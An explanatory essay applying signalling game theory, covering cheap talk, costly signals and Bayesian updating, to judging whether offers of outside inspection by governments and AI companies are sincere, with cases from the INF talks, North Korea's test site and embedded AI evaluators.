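# How to tell sincere offers of outside oversight from cheap talk and public relations

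## What an offer of oversight is and what an observer must infer

An oversight offer is a party's proposal to let outsiders inspect, audit or verify what it does. Governments make such offers in arms control talks and before elections whose results others may doubt. Companies make them to customers, regulators and the public. Some offers lead to inspections, but others fail, occasionally because the party that made them wanted them to. Outsiders have to judge which kind an offer is, usually before any inspection and often from little more than an announcement.

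Game theorists treat this as a signalling problem, in which one party knows something about itself that another does not, and the uninformed party draws conclusions from what the informed party does.

### Sender, receiver and observer

In March 1987, during talks on a treaty to remove medium-range missiles from Europe, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union station inspectors at each other's missile factories, according to the Los Angeles Times's *U.S. Proposes Permanent Monitoring of Missile Sites*. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised to take in embedded evaluators, and in October six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved in, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal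 systems.

The sender is the party that makes the offer, which is the United States in the first case and Anthropic in the second. The receiver is the party that must respond to it, which is the Soviet government in the first case and METR in the second. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the theory, builds the basic model with only an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. A public offer also has observers, who judge it from outside, whether or not the sender had them in mind. Allied governments and American voters were observers in 1987. Legislators, rival companies and newspaper readers are observers of Anthropic's offer.

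Observers often know less than receivers do. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reported that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. An evaluator negotiating with either company could learn this from the draft terms, while a member of the public might have heard only Amodei's promise.

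### Three questions about one offer

People who ask whether an offer is "real" may be asking whether the sender wants the receiver to accept it, whether anyone could hold the sender to it, or whether the inspection, if it went ahead as described, would find what matters. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes even if the answers to the others are no.

In 2018 North Korea wanted outside visitors at its nuclear test site, Punggye-ri, but offered them little oversight. That May it blew up tunnels there in front of foreign journalists, and its state news agency claimed the event would ensure "transparency", according to the South China Morning Post's *North Korea says it has completely destroyed nuclear test site*. But it invited no nuclear experts with technical training, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reports Nuclear Test Site Closure*, although it could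 have asked for inspectors from the test-ban treaty organisation. A reporter can describe an explosion and a collapsed entrance, but has no good way to establish the condition of the tunnel behind it. The invitation also didn't oblige North Korea to keep the site shut. In June 2022 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told its board of signs that North Korea had reopened one of the tunnels, possibly to prepare for a test, as The Independent reported in *North Korean building work at nuclear site is advancing, IAEA says*. Because four years had passed, this is weak evidence of what Kim Jong Un intended in 2018, but better evidence that the 2018 arrangement did nothing to prevent him from reopening the site.

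Suppose a company signs an enforceable audit contract because a large customer insists on one. The company hopes the auditors never come, and when they do, it chooses which model they see. The customer can enforce the audit, but the company does not want it, and the audit will miss problems in the other models. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers to report this kind of deception. He also cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how hard checking is even for cars. The law required emissions tests, so Volkswagen was not offering oversight, but its cars had software that recognised a test and cut emissions while it lasted. Regulators could enforce the testing and still not learn what the cars emitted on the road.

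The American proposal of 1987 comes close to the remaining combination, in which only the question about the quality of the inspection gets a yes. Inspectors who live beside a missile factory are well placed to notice missiles leaving it. Yet a proposed text binds nobody until both sides sign, and few American officials believed that the Kremlin would accept every detail of the package, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. It is harder to establish what those officials wanted, because a negotiator can expect a refusal and still hope for acceptance. If Washington was counting on a refusal, as a sceptic in Moscow might have supposed, the proposal fits the combination exactly. But an offer can become binding whatever the sender hoped for. The Soviets accepted this one, to the Americans' surprise, and the treaty's intrusive inspection rules grew out of it, according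 to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

Inspections also differ in how much of what matters they would find. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history of the negotiations, an American participant recalls that each time his team closed a loophole in its own verification plan, it found a way around the fix. The team was paralyzed because nobody was willing to say the plan was as good as it was going to get. The useful test is therefore whether an inspection would catch violations large enough to matter, because an observer who demands one that would catch everything will reject every offer.

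Observers can learn a good deal about an offer's enforceability and quality by reading its terms. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public; customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Observers can use those terms to argue about whether the offer is good enough.

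The text of an offer does not show what the sender intends. After Amodei's promise, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi judges that these fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, but credits OpenAI for acting when no one was forcing it to. That fairly describes an offer that outsiders could not enforce, but it does not settle what Altman intended in September. He may have meant the promise and then run into objections from his security team, or he may have promised more than he ever planned to give.

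A sincere sender wants the receiver to take up the offer and would carry it out. A sender can still be sincere about a useless inspection. Sincerity matters because early offers leave most details undecided, such as who gets a badge, which files count as confidential and how fast requests get an answer. A sender that wants the inspection will decide these differently from one that does not. Sincerity can also change. Brundage points out that outsiders may doubt whether a claim will stay true as well as whether it is true now, which is one reason to care about enforceability even when the sender seems to mean well.

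### Why good publicity does not settle the matter

People tend to suspect offers that make the sender look good. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, asked how much of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy was public relations and how much was serious. OpenAI had published the policy in October 2024, after a damaging row over restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but a company that sincerely wanted to protect whistleblowers would also have had reason to publish after the row and would also have enjoyed the better headlines. Brundage counts AI developers among the parties that gain from credible evidence of good conduct, because they want people to trust them. An honest developer has that motive too, perhaps more strongly, because it expects the inspection to go well.

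An observer cannot distinguish sincere from insincere senders by a shared motive alone. An offer is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere sender is more likely to make it than an insincere one.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer is 40% confident that a sender is sincere and thinks 90% of sincere senders in its position would make the offer. To draw any conclusion from the offer, the observer also needs to know what percentage of insincere senders would make it.

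Picture 100 senders, 40 of them sincere. Of those 40, 36 make the offer. If 60% of the 60 insincere senders make it too, they add another 36 offers. Half of the 72 offers then come from sincere senders, and the observer's confidence should rise from 40% to 50%, which is not much of a rise. If only 10% of the insincere senders make the offer, they add 6. Now 36 offers out of 42 are sincere, and confidence should rise to about 86%. With q for the share of insincere senders who make the offer, the general formula is:

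P(sincere, given the offer) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × q)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a version in odds that is easier to do in one's head. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observer starts at odds of 40 to 60, or two thirds. A likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 brings the odds to 1, a probability of 50%. A ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 brings them to 6, a probability of about 86%.

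The table holds the sincere share at 90%, varies the insincere share, and adds a more distrustful observer who starts at 10%.

| Insincere senders who make the offer | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 40% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 86% | 50% |
| 0% | no upper limit | 100% | 100% |

Two people can agree on how strongly an offer indicates sincerity and still reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. If one observer moves from 10% to 50% confidence that the offer is sincere and another moves from 40% to about 86%, both have responded equally to the evidence, since each has multiplied their odds by nine. So someone who remains unconvinced by a strong offer has not necessarily ignored it.

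The prospect of good press can weaken an offer as evidence of sincerity without making it evidence against the sender. If 10% of insincere senders would make an offer quietly, and the prospect of good press raises that share to 60%, the observer's confidence after seeing the offer drops from 86% to 50%. That is still higher than the 40% at which the observer began. An offer counts against the sender only if insincere senders are more likely than sincere ones to make it. This could happen if sincere senders mostly negotiate in private. If only 30% of them would announce the offer at a press conference, while 60% of insincere senders would, an announcement should lower confidence from 40% to 25%. But an observer who draws this conclusion needs a reason to think that sincere senders keep quiet, and the fact that senders get good press from an offer doesn't provide one.

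### Types, pooling and separating

A type is the hidden characteristic of the sender that the observer is trying to infer. The example has two types, sincere and insincere. The sender knows its own type, but the observer starts with only the 40%.

Types pool when they all send the same message. If every sender in the example made the offer, the observer's estimate would stay at 40%. Sobel reserves the term for cases where all types send one signal with certainty, but he notes that a receiver learns just as little when all types randomize with the same probabilities, as in the top row of the table, where 90% of each type make the offer. At the missile talks, the Soviet negotiator Obukhov declared that his side stood for "verification and inspection everywhere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*. A government that wanted inspectors and one that dreaded them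 could both have had him say that, so anyone trying to infer Soviet intentions from the sentence alone faced a pooling problem.

Types separate when their messages differ. If every sincere sender made the offer and no insincere sender did, an offer would prove sincerity and silence would prove insincerity. In the bottom row of the table, an offer does prove sincerity, but silence does not prove insincerity because one sincere sender in ten stays silent. Most real offers probably lie between pooling and separating, as the 60% and 10% cases do, and change an observer's belief without making it certain.

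The percentages in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Doctors can look up how often a test errs, but there is no comparable record of how many insincere governments have offered inspections. For an offer with no precedent, such as the first embedded evaluators, there may be no earlier cases to count. Sobel's model has a related gap, because Bayes' theorem gives the receiver no guidance when a message arrives that no type of sender was expected to send. Theorists have to add assumptions about what the receiver would believe. Audiences also misread signals, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as noisy and occasionally confusing.

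An observer can still do better than guess, mainly by describing the offer precisely. Many insincere governments would be happy with a description like "North Korea offered transparency," but far fewer would invite foreign specialists and allow them instruments and time to use them. Similarly, far fewer insincere companies would promise outside evaluation if they had to give up their veto over what the evaluators publish.

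The observer must also work out what an insincere sender would gain and lose by making the offer. In the theory, each type of sender sends the message that serves it best, given how it expects the receiver to respond, so the share of offers that are insincere depends on incentives as well as character. That share tends to be high for cheap talk, which takes nothing to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be checked. It is lower for costly signals, which are acts that burden a sincere sender less than an insincere one. Refusable offers burden the sender only if someone else accepts them. They are harder to judge because the insincere share depends on how confident an insincere sender is that the offer will be refused.

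## When costless words carry information

A government that merely says it favours inspection is engaging in cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), describe as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages".

"Costless" describes only the act of sending. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, illustrates this with an example. If a sender must pay $100 to send a message, the message is a costly signal. If the message is free but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, it is cheap talk, even though the sender loses the same amount. Because cheap talk can lead to such losses, senders sometimes have reason not to lie.

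Farrell and Rabin's simplest case is a job interview. A firm has a hard job and an easy one to fill, and only the applicant knows how able she is. If she would be bored in the easy job or overwhelmed in the hard one, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. But if the hard job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. Similarly, a state that wants foreign help destroying old chemical weapons has no reason to lie to inspectors about where they are, but a state that wants to keep them does.

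### How a wish to exaggerate blurs the message

Many senders want the receiver to believe something a little better than the truth, but not wildly better. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such a sender can convey.

Suppose the hidden fact is how safe the sender's conduct is, a number θ between 0 (worst) and 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. The sender knows θ. The receiver hears a message and then chooses a level of trust, a, on the same scale. The receiver wants trust to match safety and loses (a − θ)². The sender wants a little more trust than it deserves and loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the sender's bias. Both sides know b. A chemical company might have a modest bias of this kind if it wants a lenient regulator, but not one so lenient that an accident ruins the company.

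Exact reports cannot work here. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would add b to the truth. If the receiver subtracted b to compensate, the sender would add 2b. Farrell and Rabin point out that this makes talk useless only if messages have precise meanings. If the receiver recognises only a few coarse messages, the next higher message may be a bigger exaggeration than the sender wants.

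In equilibrium, then, the sender reveals only which interval θ lies in, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval. A sender exactly on the boundary between two intervals must find the two midpoints equally attractive. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that this fixes each cut-off from the two before it:

next cut-off = 2 × current cut-off − previous cut-off + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the widths of N intervals add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1 because the intervals fill the whole scale. Since w has to be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if

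2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b = 1/20, the left side is 12/20 with three messages, which is small enough, but 24/20 with four, which is too large. So three is the maximum. The lowest interval has width (1 − 12/20)/3 = 2/15, and each later interval is 4b = 3/15 wider than the one before it.

| Message | Values of θ for which the sender uses it | Width | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
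| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 5/15 | 3/10 |
| Highest | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 |

These three messages cut the receiver's average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.016, but they are not equally precise. The most favourable message covers more than half the scale, so senders with mediocre and spotless conduct both use it. The least favourable covers less than a seventh. When a sender wants to look safer than it is, its most flattering claims are therefore the vaguest, and an admission of trouble is the most precise thing it can credibly say. Stronger adjectives do not help a spotless sender, because a mediocre one can use them too.

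As the bias grows, the number of possible messages falls. Even two messages require b < 1/4, so at or above that level the receiver learns nothing. These figures depend on the uniform scale and the squared losses, but Crawford and Sobel prove the interval pattern for a much wider class of preferences.

A sender that wants as much trust as possible, whatever the truth, cannot convey anything on a single scale, but it may still be able to make comparisons. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale. The seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better, and truthfully naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a ministry that would never admit to a serious problem might truthfully tell inspectors which of two plants needs attention first. But Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust,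 since a small private preference for selling one good could determine what the seller says.

### Why listeners may ignore everything

Every cheap-talk model also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. This is true even when the applicant has no reason to lie. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender might as well talk at random, and the receiver is then right to ignore them.

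Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in her case. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They disbelieve the sentence if they find a motive to deceive, not merely because they could.

Wolitzky reports a more formal argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who ask whether the sender with the worst possible record would gain by confessing. At b = 1/20, that sender would like a trust level of 1/20, and confessing gets it 0. It gets 1/2 under babbling and 1/5 with two messages, both so far above what it wants that it would rather confess. With three messages it gets 1/15, which it prefers to 0, so only this equilibrium, the most informative one, survives the test.

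An observer who dismisses all diplomatic assurances as uninformative needs to show that the sender's interests differ greatly from the receiver's. But mutual cynicism can sustain itself, because officials who expect rivals to ignore their statements have little reason to word them carefully.

### Statements about what the sender will do

So far the sender has been describing a fact, but a government that says it will admit inspectors is describing its own future conduct, which it can still change. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it.

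"I'm going to the Italian place" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, because the speaker wants the other side to cooperate whether or not the promise is sincere, and does better by cheating whatever the other side does.

Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) describes a case where a statement is self-committing but not self-signalling. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0, and the other gets 8 because she has the rabbits to herself. Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The statement is self-committing because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and only 8 by hunting rabbits.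 It is not self-signalling because even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the statement gives Calliope no information about what Artemis will do. Calliope does better by hunting stag only if she is already more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will hunt it too.

Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help anyway, and Charness tested this with students in Barcelona in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). In three versions of the game, one player, the sender, marked on a slip of paper which option they intended to play, and then both players chose. When the sender announced the cooperative option, the pair reached the best outcome in 89.5% of cases, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. But when senders had to fix their choice before writing the message, the results were closer to Aumann's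 prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 12% of those who promised cooperated.

Clark, Kay and Sefton found a weaker effect in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, where both players sent messages. According to Charness, when both had announced the cooperative option, players chose it only half the time. They chose it 96% of the time in a similar game where the other player's choice made no difference to a player planning to defect. A promise thus seems less informative, though not always worthless, when the speaker wants to be believed whatever they plan to do. The prisoner's dilemma result suggests that a speaker with no reason to follow through is a more serious problem.

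The statement "We will admit inspectors" fails the self-signalling test for most senders, because a sender that plans to obstruct the inspectors also wants to be believed. Whether the statement is self-committing depends on how the receiver responds if it believes it. If a rival would respond by opening its own sites, a sender that prefers mutual openness to taking advantage of the rival has a reason to keep its word. The sender has no such reason if belief alone is enough to end sanctions.

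### Talk that can avert an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes a model in which talk achieves a good deal even though every government wants its rival to believe it is peaceful. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Most governments would prefer that neither side build, but the worst outcome for each is to be the only one without the weapons. Neither can see the other's cost of building, and a few governments have costs so low that they will build whatever happens.

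Fear of those few can lead every government to arm. In the model in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), a government arms if its cost of doing so is below μ + p(d − μ), where μ is the gain from arming alone, d is the loss from being caught unarmed, and p is the chance that the rival arms. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, μ is 5 and d is 125. Governments with costs below 5 always arm, so p is at least 5%. Every government with a cost below 11 then arms, which raises p to 11% and leads those with costs below about 18 to arm as well. After a few more rounds every government arms, although 95% of them would have preferred to stay unarmed if they could trust the other side to do the same.

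Now let each government first announce "Hawk" or "Dove". One would expect them all to say Dove. But Baliga and Sjöström construct an equilibrium in which they do not:

- Governments with high costs, the "normal" type, say Dove and mean it.
- "Very tough" governments, with the lowest costs, also say Dove, in the hope of arming against a trusting rival.
- "Fairly tough" governments, which lie in between, say Hawk. They care most about matching what the rival does, and saying Hawk removes the uncertainty. If a hawk meets a dove, both build. If two hawks meet, neither does, because each has shown that it is not one of the governments that always build.

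When both sides say Dove, each knows that the other is not fairly tough. The fear described above spread from the toughest governments to the moderate ones through the fairly tough ones, so it stops once those are ruled out. Normal governments can then risk staying unarmed.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero as the gain from arming alone becomes very small, which also makes the share of governments that always build very small. This is a demanding condition. With the numbers above, where 5% of governments always build, their equations give about a 44% chance that both sides stay unarmed. If μ falls to 1, so that 1% always build, the chance rises to about 65%. If one in a thousand always builds, it is about 86%.

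In the 5% example, 64% of governments are normal and 19% are very tough. Among those that say "Dove", 77% are normal and 23% are very tough. Hearing "Dove" makes both types more likely, because it rules out only the governments in between. The message can prevent an arms race without helping the listener tell a sincere government from a dangerous one.

Baliga and Sjöström read the 1963 test ban treaty as possibly sincere on both sides, and the 1935 naval accord, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's, as insincere on Hitler's part. These examples illustrate their model but do not test it, because historians can tell who was a dove only by knowing what happened later.

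The result assumes that one government's costs reveal nothing about the other's, that both governments speak as well as act, and that the temptation to arm alone is small. If the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, the game becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma and talk no longer helps.

### Threats that inform because they are dangerous

Trager uses a model to explain how hostile statements can be credible. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had spent nothing and staked no reputation in public, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that the answer was credible because it risked driving Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. A Germany that cared little about Austria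 would not have taken that risk.

In the model, a government decides whether to threaten a rival over some issue. The rival may back down, or it may arm, find allies, and perhaps attack. A government that would not fight has to weigh the chance of getting its way against the danger of provoking the rival and gaining nothing.

In Trager's worked example, the rival initially sees a 14% chance that the government would fight. Some governments that would not fight still make the threat, but the least resolved stay quiet. A threat therefore raises the rival's estimate to 31%, while silence lowers it to zero. The rival backs down 66% of the time after a threat and never without one. The threat is costless to make, but it carries information because a third of possible rivals would respond to it by preparing and going to war.

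This works only if neither side is too sure of the other's resolve and preparation is both costly and useful. If the rival's preparations make no difference, every government threatens and nobody learns anything. The same happens if the rival seems very likely to give way. If the rival seems very likely to prepare, even a resolved government may keep quiet to catch it off guard. Trager suggests that Israel had this reason not to warn Iraq before bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981, since a warning would probably have alerted Iraq's air defences instead of stopping construction.

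### A general statement in favour of inspection

A declaration such as the Soviet negotiator's "verification and inspection everywhere" has little of what makes cheap talk informative in these models. It falls at the end of the scale that flatters the speaker, where messages are vaguest. It also fails the self-signalling test, and praising inspection is unlikely to provoke a rival into arming itself.

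Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that almost all senders overstate their case even when lying has some downside for them, such as a penalty if an audit catches them. Receivers discount what they hear, which makes a sender that doesn't exaggerate look worse than it is, so even a sincere government has to exaggerate.

The observer from the worked example, who starts 40% confident that a sender is sincere, should therefore barely react to such a declaration. If 95% of sincere senders and 90% of insincere ones would make it, hearing it raises the observer's confidence to about 41%. If the sender declines to make it, the observer's confidence changes more, falling to 25%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that says it welcomes outside scrutiny.

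The setting can change those percentages. If Trager is right, it helps to ask who might punish the sender for its words. A defence minister who endorses inspection in front of generals who hate the idea may lose their support, and a minister who doesn't intend to admit inspectors has less reason to take that risk. A delegate who says the same thing at a disarmament conference risks almost nothing.

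## When costs separate sincere senders from insincere ones

When observers have little reason to believe what a sender says, the sender can do something that would hurt an insincere sender more than a sincere one. Suppose a company offers to open its books to an auditor, and the audit follows at once. Winning outsiders' trust is worth 5 units to the company. A sincere company spends 2 on the audit, mostly in staff time and legal fees. An insincere company spends the same 2 and loses another 8 when the auditor finds what it has been hiding, for a total of 10. The sincere company therefore gains 3 by making the offer, while the insincere company would lose 5 and so doesn't make it. An observer who knows these figures can trust any company that opens its books.

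The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for job applicants, who use their education to show employers how able they are. As Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out, Spence assumed that education did nothing to make workers more productive. Employers could still learn from it, because abler people found it easier to get. In the audit example, the two types separate if

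cost to a sincere sender < value of trust < cost to an insincere sender

The difference between the two companies' costs matters more than how large the costs are, though people often take "costly signal" to mean an expensive one. If the audit cost both companies 4, or both 400, whatever persuaded one to accept it would persuade the other, and the observer would learn nothing. If it cost the sincere company nothing and the insincere one 6, it would separate them perfectly, even though the only company to accept it would bear no cost. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little describes costly signalling in terms of messages that are easier to send for people with favourable information. So an observer shouldn't dismiss an offer just because the sender seems comfortable making it.

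The gap in the example comes from what the auditor would find, so it depends on how good the auditor is. If the auditor finds the problem with probability p, the audit costs the insincere company 2 + 8p on average, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 3/8. If p is 1/4, the average cost falls to 4, and some insincere companies will take the risk.

They won't all take it, because trust would then be worth too little. Suppose the value of trust is proportional to the observer's confidence, so that 80% confidence is worth 4. If 40% of companies are sincere and all of those make the offer, confidence settles at 80% when one insincere company in six joins them:

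0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6) = 0.8

If more insincere companies made the offer, the trust they won would no longer cover the cost of 4. An observer who knows the costs can therefore work out what share of insincere senders would make an offer.

The condition also fails when an insincere sender has more to gain. If a company could use outsiders' trust to win a contract worth 12 that it plans to abuse, it would accept even the audit that costs it 10.

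### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal and applied both to military threats. A sunk cost is one the sender incurs in sending the signal and cannot recover. A sender ties its hands when it arranges to incur a cost later only if it breaks its word. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which other scholars had often confused.

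A penalty for breaking an offer of oversight can separate sincere companies from insincere ones. Suppose a company signs a contract under which it pays 6 if it turns the auditors away. A company that plans to admit them expects to pay nothing, while a company that plans to turn them away expects to lose 6 for trust worth 5, so it won't sign. A sincere company may still expect to pay something. If there is a one-in-three chance that a security emergency will force it to cancel the audit, it pays 2 on average.

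Suppose the company instead spends 3 on a secure reading room before it has appointed any auditors. The room costs the same whether or not the company plans to let anyone use it, so a company that values being trusted at 5 will build it either way. The spending is evidence of sincerity only if sincere companies value trust more than insincere ones do. That could happen if an insincere company expects a scandal to surface within the year and so would gain little from being trusted.

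Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender bears them and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Quek separates these two differences, which gives two more kinds. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. The table gives an oversight example of each, alongside the AI examples CSET chose when it applied Quek's scheme.

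| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word reduce the cost? | Oversight example | CSET's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Building a reading room for auditors | Investing in test facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Agreeing to a penalty for turning auditors away | Publicly committing to test models |
| Instalment | Later | No | Renting offices for resident inspectors | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
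| Reducible | At the start | Yes | Posting a bond that the company gets back after the audit | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Quek's main example of an instalment cost is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, but he estimates that running one costs about $260 million a year, and the ally can count on some of that spending in advance. A government may stop paying, however, so an instalment cost may need a tied-hands arrangement to back it, such as a contract that makes early withdrawal expensive.

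To explain reducible costs, he compares a threat of war to a threat to move out after a quarrel, which is more believable from someone who has already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This would have done little to help the United States win a war, but it would have made fighting one less painful. A company that reorganises its records so that an auditor can search them has likewise done part of the work in advance, and it wastes that effort if it then refuses the audit.

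Most real signals mix several kinds. CSET defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down, which fits tied hands better than sunk costs or instalments. The scheme also doesn't compare what sincere and insincere senders would give up, which is the comparison that matters most to an observer. Honest and dishonest developers would spend about the same on a test facility. Tools that record how a data centre uses its chips would mainly trouble a developer with a use to hide, so they are the better signal even if they are cheaper.

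Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war with Country Z over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2. People may judge offers of inspection differently from threats, but the result suggests that a small bond the company recovers after the audit could be more persuasive than a small donation to an auditing institute.

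### Kydd's reassurance game

A government that offers inspection usually has to reassure a rival, whereas one that makes a threat is trying to frighten it. The government making the offer often needs reassurance too, because inspectors might be spies and the rival might not open its own sites. Kydd (2000) models this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*.

Each of two players either cooperates or doesn't. A trustworthy player likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather cheat a cooperative rival. Neither knows the other's type. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

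| Outcome | Trustworthy player gets | Untrustworthy player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player cheats a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The rival cheats the player | −1 | −1 |

Let t be the chance that the rival is trustworthy. If the two sides play only once and trustworthy rivals cooperate, a trustworthy player's expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from refusing, so cooperating is better only if t is above 1/2. Two trustworthy governments that each put the chance at a third will therefore refuse, and each will take the other's refusal as evidence for its suspicion.

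Kydd's remedy is to play an earlier round for different stakes. The ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's is α. The first round can reveal which players are trustworthy if those players cooperate in it and the others don't.

An untrustworthy player that cheats straight away gains 2αt on average and gets nothing later, because it has exposed itself. If it cooperates first to disguise its type, it expects α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t from cheating in the second. Cheating straight away is better when α is above 2t. A trustworthy player that cooperates in both rounds with a trustworthy rival expects α(3t − 1) + 2t in total, against αt if it refuses in the first round and loses the rival's trust. When t is below 1/2, cooperating is better if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). The two types separate when

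2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t)

If t is 1/3, the first round must be worth between two thirds of the second and twice as much. A smaller first step doesn't show who is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy player will also take it to set up a bigger betrayal. A larger one is too dangerous for a trustworthy player.

Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy players must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. In the table, both types lose the same amount if the rival cheats. But an untrustworthy player gets less from mutual cooperation, and by cooperating it gives up a chance to cheat. That lost opportunity separates the two types, as the auditor's discoveries did in the company example.

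According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can always find steps of the right size, however little they trust each other at first. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about their rivals, reply that such steps rarely exist in practice. With these payoffs, the interval never closes, which supports Kydd, but if t is 1/10 it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, which supports the realists. A government would have to choose a first step worth between 20% and 25% of the main agreement, and its rival would have to measure it the same way, but no negotiator can value access to a missile factory that precisely.

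### Gorbachev's unilateral steps

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon began taking steps that did not depend on an American reply. On 28 July he announced that Soviet nuclear tests would stop on 6 August. He renewed the halt several times and kept to it until the United States tested again in February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a history of such steps for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the halt lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

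Reagan thought the Soviet halt to nuclear testing was largely propaganda. He told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests, so a mutual halt would keep the Americans from catching up. Some of his officials believed that Moscow had tested unusually often just before the halt began. Others remembered that Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. On this view, an insincere Soviet Union could stop testing about as easily as a sincere one.

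Gorbachev made things worse by writing to Reagan privately only a day before he told the public. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, later called this typical Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to raise such measures in private first if they want to build trust.

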